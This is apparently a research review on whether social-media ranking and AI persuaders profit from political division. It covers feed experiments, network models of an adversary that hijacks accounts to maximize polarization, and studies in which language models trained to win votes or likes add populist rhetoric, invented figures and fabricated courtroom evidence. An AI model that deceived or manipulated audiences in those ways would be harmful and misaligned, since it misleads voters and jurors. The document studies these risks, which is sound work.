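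The tweets Twitter selected were more partisan and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 SD. Among political tweets, the biggest difference was in anger, at 0.75 SD. Because both lists reflected whom the person had chosen to follow, that choice alone can't explain the differences. Participants also said Twitter's selection made them feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 SD. They answered straight after reading each tweet, though, so this may have been a passing reaction.

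Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Participants slightly preferred Twitter's selection overall (by 0.06 SD), but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological list (by 0.18 SD). Twitter's own tests had found that its ranking kept people on the platform longer. So at least for politics, the system seems to have shown people tweets that held their attention but that they would rather not have seen.

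One possible remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want. The researchers simulated this by choosing the ten tweets that each person had rated highest from the combined lists. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common in both selections, and the effect on how readers felt about those opponents didn't differ significantly. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favor of the less hostile one, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

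### Turning ranking off, and turning it on

During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to test whether turning off engagement ranking would make people dislike their political opponents less. They replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones and measured the effects over up to three months. These users spent less time on the platforms, and the political content they saw changed substantially, with more of it coming from moderate sources. The researchers detected no effect on affective polarization or political attitudes. Related experiments on Meta's platforms reduced reshared posts, moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed or removed political advertisements, and these didn't reduce polarization either.

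The simplest interpretation is that ranking has little to do with polarization. Germano and colleagues object that three months may be too short to see an effect, and that the experiment changed the feeds of only a small fraction of users. Everyone else, including politicians and publishers, still had reason to write posts that would do well in a ranked feed, and some of those posts reached the people with chronological feeds. Milli and colleagues similarly argue that if ranking has led people to write angrier posts, a chronological feed will contain angrier posts too.

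Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer another explanation. Ranking may have lasting effects that turning it off doesn't reverse, so they tested what happens when people turn it on. In the summer of 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. They did this without X's involvement. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching in both directions:

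| Outcome | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | No significant effect |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 SD | No significant effect |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | No significant effect |
| Partisanship and affective polarization, combined | No significant effect | No significant effect |

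Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, and posts from news organizations 58% less common. People who turned ranking on also began following more conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Turning ranking off may do so little because the accounts people found through it stay in their feeds.

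That would help explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in political attitudes, but it doesn't explain their result for affective polarization. On X, turning ranking on had no detectable effect on affective polarization, so there was no known effect that could persist. The people who had been using the chronological feed had also chosen it. They were older and more educated on average and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, but the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

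This experiment is mostly evidence of directional influence, because the feed moved opinions towards one side without making people like their opponents any less. The researchers can't say why X favoured conservative posts. Elon Musk's purchase of the company the year before can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier study found that the ranking Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-wing content.

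Directional influence can still push opinions apart if only one side responds to it. Suppose four people hold opinions of 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, and a feed raises only the upper two, to 0.8. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and polarization, measured as the sum of squared distances from the average, rises from 0.04 to 0.16. Something like this may have happened on X, where the effects seem to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to establish this reliably. If it did happen, opinions could have moved further apart while feelings about the other party stayed the same.

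### Moving hostile posts up and down

A chronological feed can contain many hostile posts, so turning off ranking is an imprecise way to test whether those posts matter. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), targeted hostile posts directly. The researchers used a language model to score political posts on X for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. About a tenth of what participants saw was hostile by this standard.

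The experiment involved 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024 and lasted ten days. Nothing changed for the first three. For the next seven, a browser extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added them to the feeds of others. Each treated group had its own control group. The researchers used a feeling thermometer to measure warmth towards supporters of the other party:

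| Treatment | Change in exposure to hostile posts | Change in warmth the day after |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91% | +2.1 degrees |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.5 degrees |

Both changes in warmth were statistically significant, but the margins of error ran from almost nothing to more than 4 degrees. The two effects were about the same size, although the changes in exposure were very different. Perhaps a few extra hostile posts a day do a lot of damage, or perhaps the experiment was too small to measure how warmth varies with exposure. Participants also felt angrier and sadder when their feeds had more hostile posts, and less so when they had fewer, but the researchers did not detect these differences in the survey afterwards.

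*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer and larger test. From September 2024 to February 2025, the researchers altered what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit on desktop computers. One group kept its normal feeds, and five others each got a different ranking system. The first system promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The second did the same and also ranked insults and moral outrage lower. The third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties by showing, for example, liberals taking conservative positions. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets of varying political leanings.

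On average, the five systems reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.03 SD. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on empathy for the other side or support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that only two of the systems had a significant effect on polarization individually. One added news, and the other both promoted constructive posts and moved hostile ones down. The differences between the five were too small to say which worked best.

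The two experiments show that changing what people see can change how they feel about the other party, but not that engagement ranking makes those feelings worse than a chronological feed would. The direct evidence on that comparison still comes from the experiments on Meta's platforms and on X, neither of which detected an effect on affective polarization.

### Do small effects add up?

Stray and colleagues estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. A reduction of 1.5 degrees therefore equals about two and a half years of growth. The same reduction sounds smaller when given as 0.03 standard deviations, and people who think feeds matter tend to describe it in years.

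The researchers have good reasons to think the experiments underestimate the effect. The browser extensions worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. The people around each participant also still had their usual feeds. If a platform changed everyone's feed, people who became less hostile might post fewer hostile things, and politicians and journalists who wanted an audience would have a reason to adapt to the new feed. The Italian survey evidence fits this. Facebook's update reached everyone at once, and the estimated effect on affective polarization was about four times as large as the one Stray and colleagues found, though the evidence that Facebook caused it is much weaker. Gauthier and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook became less politically polarized, so using a platform may have effects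 that changing its feed doesn't remove.

Another view is that polarization has deeper causes and feeds contribute little. Americans' feeling-thermometer ratings of the opposite party have fallen by 24 degrees since 1978, and the decline began long before ranked feeds existed. When Piccardi and colleagues removed nine tenths of the hostile posts from people's feeds, ratings rose by about 2 degrees. They recruited only people who saw political posts on X, so the effect is probably smaller for people who see little political content. Users also often choose one-sided content, as they did when Milli and colleagues asked what they wanted to see. Research on YouTube likewise found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites rather than through its recommendations.

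The effects can't accumulate for long at the rate seen on X, because someone who rated the other party at 24 degrees and lost another 2.5 every week would reach zero in about ten weeks. The effect after six months in the larger experiment was no bigger than the effect after one week in the smaller one, although the treatments and measures differed. Stray and colleagues suspect that the effect they measured had already leveled off. Their team's announcement calls the effects "potentially compounding", but if the effect on each person has leveled off, any further growth would have to come from changes in what other people post.

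The experiments give little support to the idea that feeds caused most of the long decline in feelings between the parties. Feeds could still have a moderate effect across a whole population, since no researcher has randomly changed the feeds of entire communities and waited to see how people's posts changed. Small effects would also matter to a system that reached hundreds of millions of people, if it gained something from each person.

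### Whether division pays

None of these experiments tests whether a ranking system earns more from people once they are divided. At most, they measure whether divisive posts attract engagement while people are looking at them, and the results are mixed. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Moving hostile posts up or down had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reshares. However, the reshare rate was about twice as high among people who saw more hostility (1.07% against 0.52%), so a larger study might find a significant difference.

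Stray and colleagues found that their new rankings reduced active use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. They don't know why. On X, at least, it was apparently possible to make users slightly less polarized and keep them slightly longer. But Stray and colleagues also cite an earlier field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues as causal evidence that toxic content increases engagement.

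None of these results separates the appeal of the posts from changes in the reader. The people who spent longer on X may have liked the new posts, or they may have changed in a way that makes them enjoy X more. To find out, researchers could use an experiment like this to make one group more hostile to the opposing party than a second group, then give both groups the same feed and measure which uses it more. If the more hostile group did, it would show that making people more hostile increases their use of the feed.

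None of the researchers retrained a ranking system to find out whether it would act on such an incentive. Most worked from outside the platforms, either reordering posts after the platform had ranked them or comparing its ranking with a chronological feed. The experiments with Meta also compared ready-made feeds. The hostile tweets that Milli and colleagues found also have a simpler explanation. In April 2023, Twitter's system ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement with each one, such as whether the user would reply or spend at least two minutes on it. A system like that will promote angry tweets if people reply to them.

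## Mathematical models of persuaders who gain from division

The experiments on real feeds did not establish whether a system would gain anything from a more divided audience. Some researchers have instead assumed such a gain, or given an imaginary persuader a goal that division might serve, and calculated what the persuader would do. These calculations show what a polarizing strategy would look like and when it would benefit the persuader, but they can't show that any real system behaves that way.

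### How opinions settle in a network

Models in which division is the persuader's goal mostly build on the Friedkin-Johnsen model of 1990. Each person in it has two opinions on a topic, both between 0 and 1. The innate opinion is what the person would think if left alone, and it stays fixed. The expressed opinion is what the person tells their friends, and it shifts as they talk. At each step, everyone replaces their expressed opinion with a weighted average:

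new zᵢ = (sᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzⱼ) / (1 + Σ wᵢⱼ)

Here sᵢ is person i's innate opinion, zⱼ is the expressed opinion of a friend j, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of their tie, between 0 and 1. Σ sums over all of i's friends. A person's innate opinion always has a weight of 1, so friends have more influence on someone who has many strong ties.

After enough steps the expressed opinions stop changing, and they then satisfy

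z = (I + L)⁻¹s

Here s and z are the lists of everyone's innate and expressed opinions. L, the network's Laplacian matrix, has one row and one column per person. Each person's total tie strength is on the diagonal, −wᵢⱼ is in the cell for each pair of friends, and the other cells are 0. I is the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and the exponent −1 means the inverse matrix. Each row of (I + L)⁻¹ gives the weight of each person's innate opinion in one person's expressed opinion, and the weights in a row add up to 1.

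For two friends with a tie of strength 1, the tables are:

| | L | (I + L)⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 1, −1 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| Second person | −1, 1 | 1/3, 2/3 |

Each friend therefore expresses two thirds of their own innate opinion plus one third of the other's. If their innate opinions are 0 and 1, they express 1/3 and 2/3.

Polarization (P) and disagreement (D) are then

P = Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²

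D = Σ wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)²

where z̄ is the average expressed opinion. The sum for P covers every person, and the sum for D covers every pair of friends once. For the two friends, P is 0.056 and D is 0.111. Without any talk between them, P would have been 0.5. In this model, conversation can only bring people closer together, and it never changes the group's average opinion.

### A persuader rewarded for division

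*Network disruption* (Chen and Rácz, 2020), later published as *An Adversarial Model of Network Disruption* (2022), adds an adversary to this model. The adversary can take over up to *k* accounts and give each any innate opinion. It can't add friends or make the accounts ignore their friends, because either might arouse suspicion. It tries to maximize polarization, disagreement or a combination of the two.

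Suppose two friends with a tie of strength 1 both start with an innate opinion of 0.5, and the adversary controls the second friend's account:

| Second friend's innate opinion | Expressed opinions | Average | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Raised to 1 | 0.667, 0.833 | 0.75 | 0.0139 |
| Lowered to 0 | 0.333, 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.0139 |

The polarizing adversary doesn't care which extreme it moves the account to, because the formula for P depends only on distances between opinions. Replacing every opinion x with 1 − x changes who is on which side but leaves all the distances the same. Chen and Rácz therefore call the adversary's choice of extreme "arbitrary". A partisan would care a lot about the choice, because the average opinion ends up at 0.75 in one case and 0.25 in the other.

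The adversary is exactly indifferent between pushing a friend to 0 and pushing one to 1 only when its audience starts out balanced. If both friends start at 0.7, lowering one to 0 produces polarization of 0.027, while raising one to 1 produces only 0.005, so the adversary prefers 0. If both start at 0.3, it prefers 1. A polarizing persuader whose audience leans one way can therefore look like a partisan of the minority view, but unlike a partisan, it switches sides when the audience does.

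An adversary that controls both friends' accounts would send them to opposite extremes, raising polarization to 0.056. The second account adds three times as much polarization as the first did. A partisan with two accounts would send both to the same extreme and create no polarization. Under this model, we would therefore expect a persuader who wants division and has several accounts to post on both sides, as the Uncle Spam operators did.

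Chen and Rácz proved that in any network where everyone has at least one friend, the adversary's best plan gives each altered account an innate opinion of exactly 0 or 1. The reason is that if one account's innate opinion x varies and everything else stays fixed, polarization follows a U-shaped curve, which is highest at one of its ends. In the two-person case, the curve is (x − 0.5)²/18. The account's friends still moderate what it expresses, so in the table above, an innate opinion of 1 is expressed as 0.833.

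They also proved a limit on the damage. If P is the polarization before the attack and P′ the polarization after it,

P′ ≤ P + 3k

The limit exists because each person's innate opinion has a total influence of 1, spread over the whole network. Altering *k* innate opinions can therefore change everyone's expressed opinions by at most *k* in total. Disagreement can increase by at most 8*k* times the largest total strength of any one person's ties.

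### What the attack did to real networks

Chen and Rácz simulated the attack on a network of 548 Twitter users who had discussed the 2013 Delhi elections, with connections and opinions drawn from Twitter data. Altering 20 accounts, about 3.6% of the total, raised polarization from 0.29 to 2.34 and disagreement from 0.48 to 2.12. In a network of 556 Reddit users, altering 20 accounts raised both measures roughly tenfold.

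The adversary in these tests knew every tie and every opinion. Chen and Rácz also tried simpler methods that used only some of this information. One of these often did nearly as well, but others did relatively poorly on the Twitter network. Chen and Rácz conclude that a disruptive campaign needn't be sophisticated.

Polarization rose eightfold, but the Twitter users had started out very close together. Their typical distance from the average opinion, which is the square root of polarization per user, rose from 0.023 to 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1. Before the attack, the users' innate opinions were about 0.08 from the average, so the attack undid much of the moderating effect of conversation but did not drive users further apart than their innate opinions had been. The increase was far below the theoretical limit, which is 60 for 20 accounts.

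Some of the increase comes from the altered accounts themselves, since the formula includes them in the group. Suppose an account has one friend, who stays at 0.5. If the adversary changes the account's innate opinion to 1, the account will express 0.75 and add about 0.06 to polarization, though it has persuaded nobody. Chen and Rácz dropped three Reddit users with no connections for a similar reason. Measuring how much polarization rose among the other 528 Twitter users would be useful, because they are the people a real campaign would divide.

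In one test, on a simulated network of two communities with opposing views, giving random extreme opinions to random accounts unexpectedly reduced polarization. Chen and Rácz suspect that the effect of an extreme opinion depended heavily on which community the account belonged to. An extreme liberal in a conservative community, for example, may pull that community toward the centre. So extreme content doesn't always divide people, and a persuader that wants to divide them reliably has to adapt to its audience.

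A learning system could do this by trial and error. Mohamed Zareer and Rastko Selmic, of Concordia University in Montreal, have studied how reinforcement learning could maximise polarization. They found that bots trained this way could sow division on a social network with very little data, according to *AI-fuelled polarization can amplify division, researchers and activists warn*, an article in the student newspaper The Link. This weakens the objection that an attacker would need Chen and Rácz's complete map of the network. But the researchers set out to maximise division, as Sparr did with the simulated recommender. Their work is evidence that a system could learn to divide people if someone wanted it to, but it doesn't show that a system with another goal would.

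### Division as insurance

A persuader may also divide people while pursuing an ordinary political goal. Suppose five voters all have an opinion of 0.4 on a policy, and each will vote for it if their opinion reaches 0.5. A persuader who wants the policy adopted needs three votes. Moving three voters to 0.5 takes a total change of 0.3, while moving all five takes 0.5. Persuading only three therefore takes less change, but it splits a group that had agreed three to two.

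The split is only a by-product here, because a unanimous vote would have suited the persuader just as well. But a persuader that might later want the opposite policy has a reason to prefer the split. It can reverse a three-to-two majority by changing one voter's mind, whereas it would have to change three to reverse a unanimous vote.

In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) turned this reasoning into an economic model. An elite governs a country and needs the support of at least half the public to enact any policy. In each period it learns which of two policies it prefers, and this preference may change between periods. It earns a benefit H whenever it gets its preferred policy. It can also pay to change *p*, the share of the public that supports the first policy. Large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones, and *p* stays at its new level until the elite changes it again.

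Kunievsky defines polarization as closeness to an even split, which can be measured by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of supporters. If supporters count as 1 and opponents as 0, this equals the sum of squared distances from the mean divided by the number of people.

As an illustration, let H be 1 and let the cost of persuasion be 10 times the square of the change in *p*. The public is 80% in favour of a policy that the elite also wants at the moment. There is one more period to come, and the elite is equally likely to want either policy then. These are three of its options, leaving aside any discount for later costs:

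| Support the elite leaves behind | Cost now | Average cost later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

The elite's best choice is 70%. It pays to make a policy less popular even though it currently wants that policy and already has the votes for it. A persuader committed to the policy would never do this. The elite does it because winning a majority for the opposite policy will then be cheaper if it changes its mind.

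Kunievsky proves that under these conditions a single elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it closer to an even split, and if opinion reaches 50% the elite keeps it there. The pull toward 50% is stronger when the elite cares more about the future or has more to gain from getting its way.

Division is an instrumental strategy here, and it passes the test that Ward and colleagues applied to the man who burned down his garage. If the elite knew that it would want the same policy next time, it would not need to prepare for a change of policy and would leave support at 80%. But the elite still wants one particular policy in every period, so anyone looking for a persuader with no preference would overlook it.

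In the model, AI makes persuasion cheaper, and Kunievsky argues that a single elite would then push the public towards an even split faster. In the illustration, though, cheaper persuasion also makes the insurance less valuable. If persuasion cost a tenth as much, 70% would still be the best choice, but it would save the elite only 0.015 instead of 0.15, while the policy would still be worth 1. Kunievsky leaves out polarization's harms, such as political violence and difficulty in solving shared problems. If even a little of that harm fell on the elite, it could easily outweigh such a small saving.

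### When persuaders compete

Kunievsky then adds a second elite that always wants the opposite of the first, and the two take turns in power. An easily swayed public is now a danger to each elite as well as an advantage, because its rival can sway the public too.

With the same numbers as before, suppose the first elite reduces support from 80% to 70%. If the rival then prefers the other policy, it will bring support down to 50%, because it gains 1 at a cost of 0.4. It would do the same from 80%, at a cost of 0.9. But it won't accept a cost above 1, so it won't move opinion by more than about 32 percentage points. The first elite therefore does best by raising support slightly, to 82%, where the rival won't try to change it. Without a rival, an elite facing the same public and costs would have made people more divided.

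Kunievsky calls this position a "semi-lock". It only partly protects the first elite, which may itself want the other policy by then. In that case, the rival would be glad to keep the existing policy.

How large a majority has to be to deter the rival depends on the price of persuasion:

| Cost of persuasion (multiple of the squared change) | Support needed to deter the rival |
|---|---|
| 10 | 82% |
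| 5 | 95% |
| Below 4 | Not even 100% is enough |

As persuasion gets cheaper, an elite needs a more united public to deter its rival, until no amount of unity is enough. Kunievsky's simulations over 600 periods fit this. When persuasion was expensive, a large majority could last indefinitely because neither elite found it worth disturbing. When persuasion was very cheap, neither elite could deter the other, so both did better with a public that was easy to win back, and opinion moved towards an even split. Competition between elites can protect a society from this kind of polarization, but perhaps not once AI has made persuasion cheap enough.

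Competition does more harm in *AI and Social Media* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2025), whose economic model has two channels. In the social media channel, platforms use AI to maximise engagement, which leads to recommendations that shield people from views they disagree with. Voters become more polarized, and then so do the parties. In the digital advertising channel, competition between parties makes targeted advertisements more profitable for platforms than subscriptions, and these advertisements polarize voters further. If one party is dominant, subscriptions are more profitable and the effects disappear.

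In Kunievsky's model, the pull towards division is most reliable when a single elite is in charge, whereas in the model with platforms and parties it depends on the parties being competitive. The two results are compatible because division has a different cause in each model. Kunievsky's elite divides people to make them easier to sway later. The platforms and parties want revenue and votes, and division is a by-product of how they get them.

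### How far to trust the assumptions

All these models treat opinion as a position on a single question. By Kunievsky's measure, a country split evenly over daylight saving time would be as polarized as one on the verge of civil war. Divisions are probably more dangerous when the same people oppose each other on many issues, which a single-issue model can't represent. None of the models includes affective polarization either.

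Averaging is a strong assumption because it means that any contact between two people in the Friedkin-Johnsen model pulls their opinions together, however much they disagree. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed the reverse for their simulated users, who became more partisan after seeing articles from the other side. In bounded-confidence models, people listen only to those whose opinions are already fairly close to their own. An account that moved to an extreme might then lose its audience, so the rule that altered accounts should always do so may not hold.

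In *Assessing the Impact of Interventions*, a thesis from the Technical University of Vienna, Stonek (2025) compared interventions in the two kinds of model. Interventions calculated with one model did not increase polarization or disagreement when Stonek applied them in another. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to intervene without doing harm, and it suggests caution about predictions of damage from only one model.

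The networks drawn from real data are partly inferred. Software estimated the Twitter users' opinions from the wording of their tweets, and Chen and Rácz took the latest estimate as each user's innate opinion, although by then the users had been talking to each other for some time. The Reddit data linked two people if they had both posted in at least two of the same other forums, even if they had never communicated. An attack that works on such a network might have much less effect if the linked people don't know or trust each other.

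Persuasion is also easy in these models. Chen and Rácz's adversary can change an account's innate opinion from one extreme to the other at no cost, and the account's friends still trust it. That may fairly describe a hijacked account, but not a stranger's posts, and real readers mostly ignored the Uncle Spam accounts. Kunievsky includes a cost of persuasion but assumes that its effects last until someone pays to reverse them. If opinions drift back as quickly as the warmth produced by Lira Luttges and colleagues' chatbot faded, an elite that paid to lower support from 80% to 70% could lose that insurance before needing it.

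### The same mathematics in reverse

Chen and Rácz took their formulas from researchers who wanted to reduce polarization. Musco and colleagues had asked which friendships, or which changes to innate opinions, would minimize the sum of polarization and disagreement. They found that existing networks are far from optimal, and that a network with very few connections can be close to optimal.

*Towards Consensus* (Rácz and Rigobon, 2022) models a planner who can change a limited number of connections in a network. Individuals and platforms may both have reasons to favour connections between people who agree, which can increase polarization over time. The planner instead connects people who disagree. A few such changes often reduced polarization substantially, including in networks that began with strongly separated communities. This result depends on the averaging assumption, since new connections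 between opponents would increase polarization if people reacted against each other.

In *PACIFIER*, Liao, Zhang and Zhou (2026) trained a neural network to choose which users to moderate, and in what order. Their program can set a user's innate opinion to neutral, keep the user's expressed opinion at neutral, or remove the user. One version uses reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward the less polarization remains after each step. The researchers trained it only on simulated networks of up to 50 people, then tested it on 15 Twitter networks, the largest with 155,599 users. When it kept expressed opinions neutral, it did 21% better on average than the best competing method. When it could change only innate opinions, an older mathematical method did 7% better on the ten networks small enough for that method to handle.

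Liao and colleagues measure polarization by distance from a neutral opinion instead of from the group's average. By their measure, a group that unanimously holds an extreme opinion is as polarized as possible, whereas by the sum of squares it isn't polarized at all. A system with their reward would therefore try to moderate the opinions of a group even if its members all agreed.

They also didn't know what the Twitter users thought, so they divided each network into two camps and assigned the camps opposite extreme opinions. As a result, the network of people who retweeted each other about Mother's Day scored 0.94 out of 1 for polarization, and the network for the film *Jurassic World* scored 0.91. The scores measure how separate the groups were, not how strongly they disagreed.

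The researchers also compared the reinforcement-learning version, which plans ahead, with one that considers only the immediate effect of each choice. Planning ahead made little difference when the program neutralised innate opinions. But when it removed users from the Twitter networks, the version that planned ahead did 38% better, because each removal changed who could influence whom afterwards. Planning ahead would presumably also help a system raise polarization by changing who hears from whom, as a recommender can.

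## Language models trained to win votes and attention

In the mathematical models, persuaders gained from division because researchers had written that gain into the equations. Researchers can run a less artificial test with language models by rewarding a model for winning votes or likes, but not for causing division, and seeing what it writes after training.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried this with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small models that anyone can download and retrain. In the election task, the models read biographies of American congressional candidates and wrote one-paragraph campaign speeches. In the social media task, they turned news articles into posts meant to get as many likes as possible. In the sales task, they wrote pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. El and Zou also instructed the models to stay faithful to the source in every task.

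### Learning from an audience of film characters

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character saw two competing messages about the same candidate, article or product, then commented on them and chose one.

El and Zou used these reactions in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the message that most characters preferred, discards the other, and trains the model to write more like the winner. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the characters' comments. A vote can't show which part of a speech the voter liked, but a comment can. Training with text feedback minimises

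−log π(winner | source) − λ Σ log π(commentᵢ | source, both messages)

π is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, and Σ sums over the 20 comments. The first term is small if the model is likely to write the winning message, and the second is small if it predicts the comments well. λ is the weight of the second term, which El and Zou set to 1. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term.

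The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new subjects per task. A win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference. With text feedback, Llama reached 54.9% and Qwen 53.0% in the election task. In the social media task, Llama reached 52.4% and Qwen 57.5%.

A third model, GPT-4o, checked every message for harmful content. One check looked for charged populist language, such as "take back" or "fight for the people". Another, for what El and Zou call disinformation, looked for figures that did not appear in the source. These are the shares of messages that GPT-4o flagged:

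| Content | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populist language in speeches | Qwen | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| | Llama | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| Added figures in speeches | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Added figures in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

El and Zou report a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's posts, with the number of flagged posts rising from 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's flagged posts fell from about 80 to 57 even though its posts also became more popular, so adding figures wasn't the only way to gain popularity. The check is a crude test of disinformation because it flags a true figure from outside the article but misses a false claim with no number in it.

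The paper's abstract mixes the two models' election results. It reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but the gain is Llama's and the two increases are Qwen's under rejection fine-tuning. That training raised Qwen's win rate by only 2.4 points, so its harmful content rose about twice as much per point gained as the abstract suggests. Llama's gain came with 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist rhetoric.

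### Populist speeches without a divided audience

The populism result is closest to polarization. In one of El and Zou's examples, the untrained model described a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while both trained versions described him as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The trained versions introduced an enemy, although the reward did not explicitly require one.

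This result also held up best when El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language rose again in both models with both methods, by 14% to 25% of its starting rate. Added figures in speeches did not increase on average this time.

The size of the effect is less certain. Before training with either audience, Llama used populist language in 23.0% of speeches in the first set of experiments and 20.9% in the second. That difference is larger than the increase after training with the film characters. Populism rose in all eight comparisons, which is better evidence of an effect than any single figure.

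El and Zou tested only the sales task on human readers. In 925 choices between product descriptions, people preferred the trained Llama's version 56.2% of the time, close to its win rate in the simulation. The results for the political task may not transfer to people as well. A real electorate includes progressives, who might vote against a candidate for attacking the "radical progressive left", and Dorothy's vote doesn't predict theirs well.

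Nobody measured whether the audience became more divided, and this audience could hardly have done so. GPT-4o-mini played the characters from the same short descriptions each time, so a speech couldn't change how they would vote on the next one. Training also rewarded each message separately, so the models had nothing to gain from changing how the audience would respond to later messages. Rejection fine-tuning treated a message that won by 11 votes to 9 exactly like one that won by 20 to 0, so a split vote brought no extra reward.

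Divisive rhetoric increased under these conditions even though dividing the audience couldn't have been a means of earning reward. Any division that such speeches caused among real voters would therefore be a by-product. Populist language doesn't necessarily set one party against the other, since people on both sides may agree that "the system is broken".

If a campaign kept retraining its model on real voters, and populist speeches made those voters more receptive to populism, each round of training would favour such speeches more than the last. The model could then reinforce this change in its audience without planning to cause it.

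### Later experiments with jurors and Reddit votes

El and Zou didn't establish whether the harmful content itself won votes or only accompanied some other change in style that did. Wei, Desai and colleagues looked at this more closely in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026). They had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in 1,221 criminal trials from the records of London's Old Bailey, with a larger model as the juror. The prosecutor had three turns to argue from a fixed list of evidence and was rewarded mainly for increasing the juror's stated probability of conviction.

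Before training, the smaller prosecutor raised the belief in guilt of a juror who started at 10% by an average of 49 percentage points. After training, the average rise was 86 points, so the juror typically finished almost certain of guilt. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per trial to more than six. Of the 42 persuasion strategies the researchers tracked, misrepresentation, invented evidence and pressure on the juror to change their belief were among the most strongly associated with success, after adjusting for the strength of each case. Logical argument was also associated with success. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest methods, so training could favour whichever the model found first.

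Some of the invention was unintentional. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising invented claims as false, even when the researchers asked them outside the trial. The best remedy combined instructions on acceptable strategies, a few honest examples and a penalty for misconduct. Such a penalty works only on behaviour that someone has thought to look for, so it would catch invented evidence but not a truthful speech that set one group against another.

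This experiment concerns directional influence, since a prosecutor wants one verdict from one juror, and it relies on a simulated audience. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) instead used real people's reactions. They trained a small model on about 400,000 Reddit comments to predict which would score well with voters, then used its predictions as the reward in training six other language models.

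Training the six models to be popular did not consistently make them more toxic. Toxicity fell in five of them and barely changed in the sixth after training on ordinary chatbot conversations, while after training on Reddit conversations it rose in three and fell in three. Truthfulness fell in all six models after training on ordinary conversations. Scott and Roberts did not test for political bias, and most of their models' conversations were not about politics.

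What a model learns may depend on whether it is rewarded for likes or shares. *The Politics Attention Makes* (2026) compares the language associated with each. Posts with personal stories, respect and compassion tended to get more likes on every platform studied. On X, posts with insults, attacks on people's identity and toxicity tended to get more shares, while on Bluesky, neutral, less emotional posts tended to get more reposts. These associations don't prove that insults cause posts to spread, but they suggest that hostility would be rewarded more in a model trained to get shares on X than in El and Zou's models, which competed for likes.

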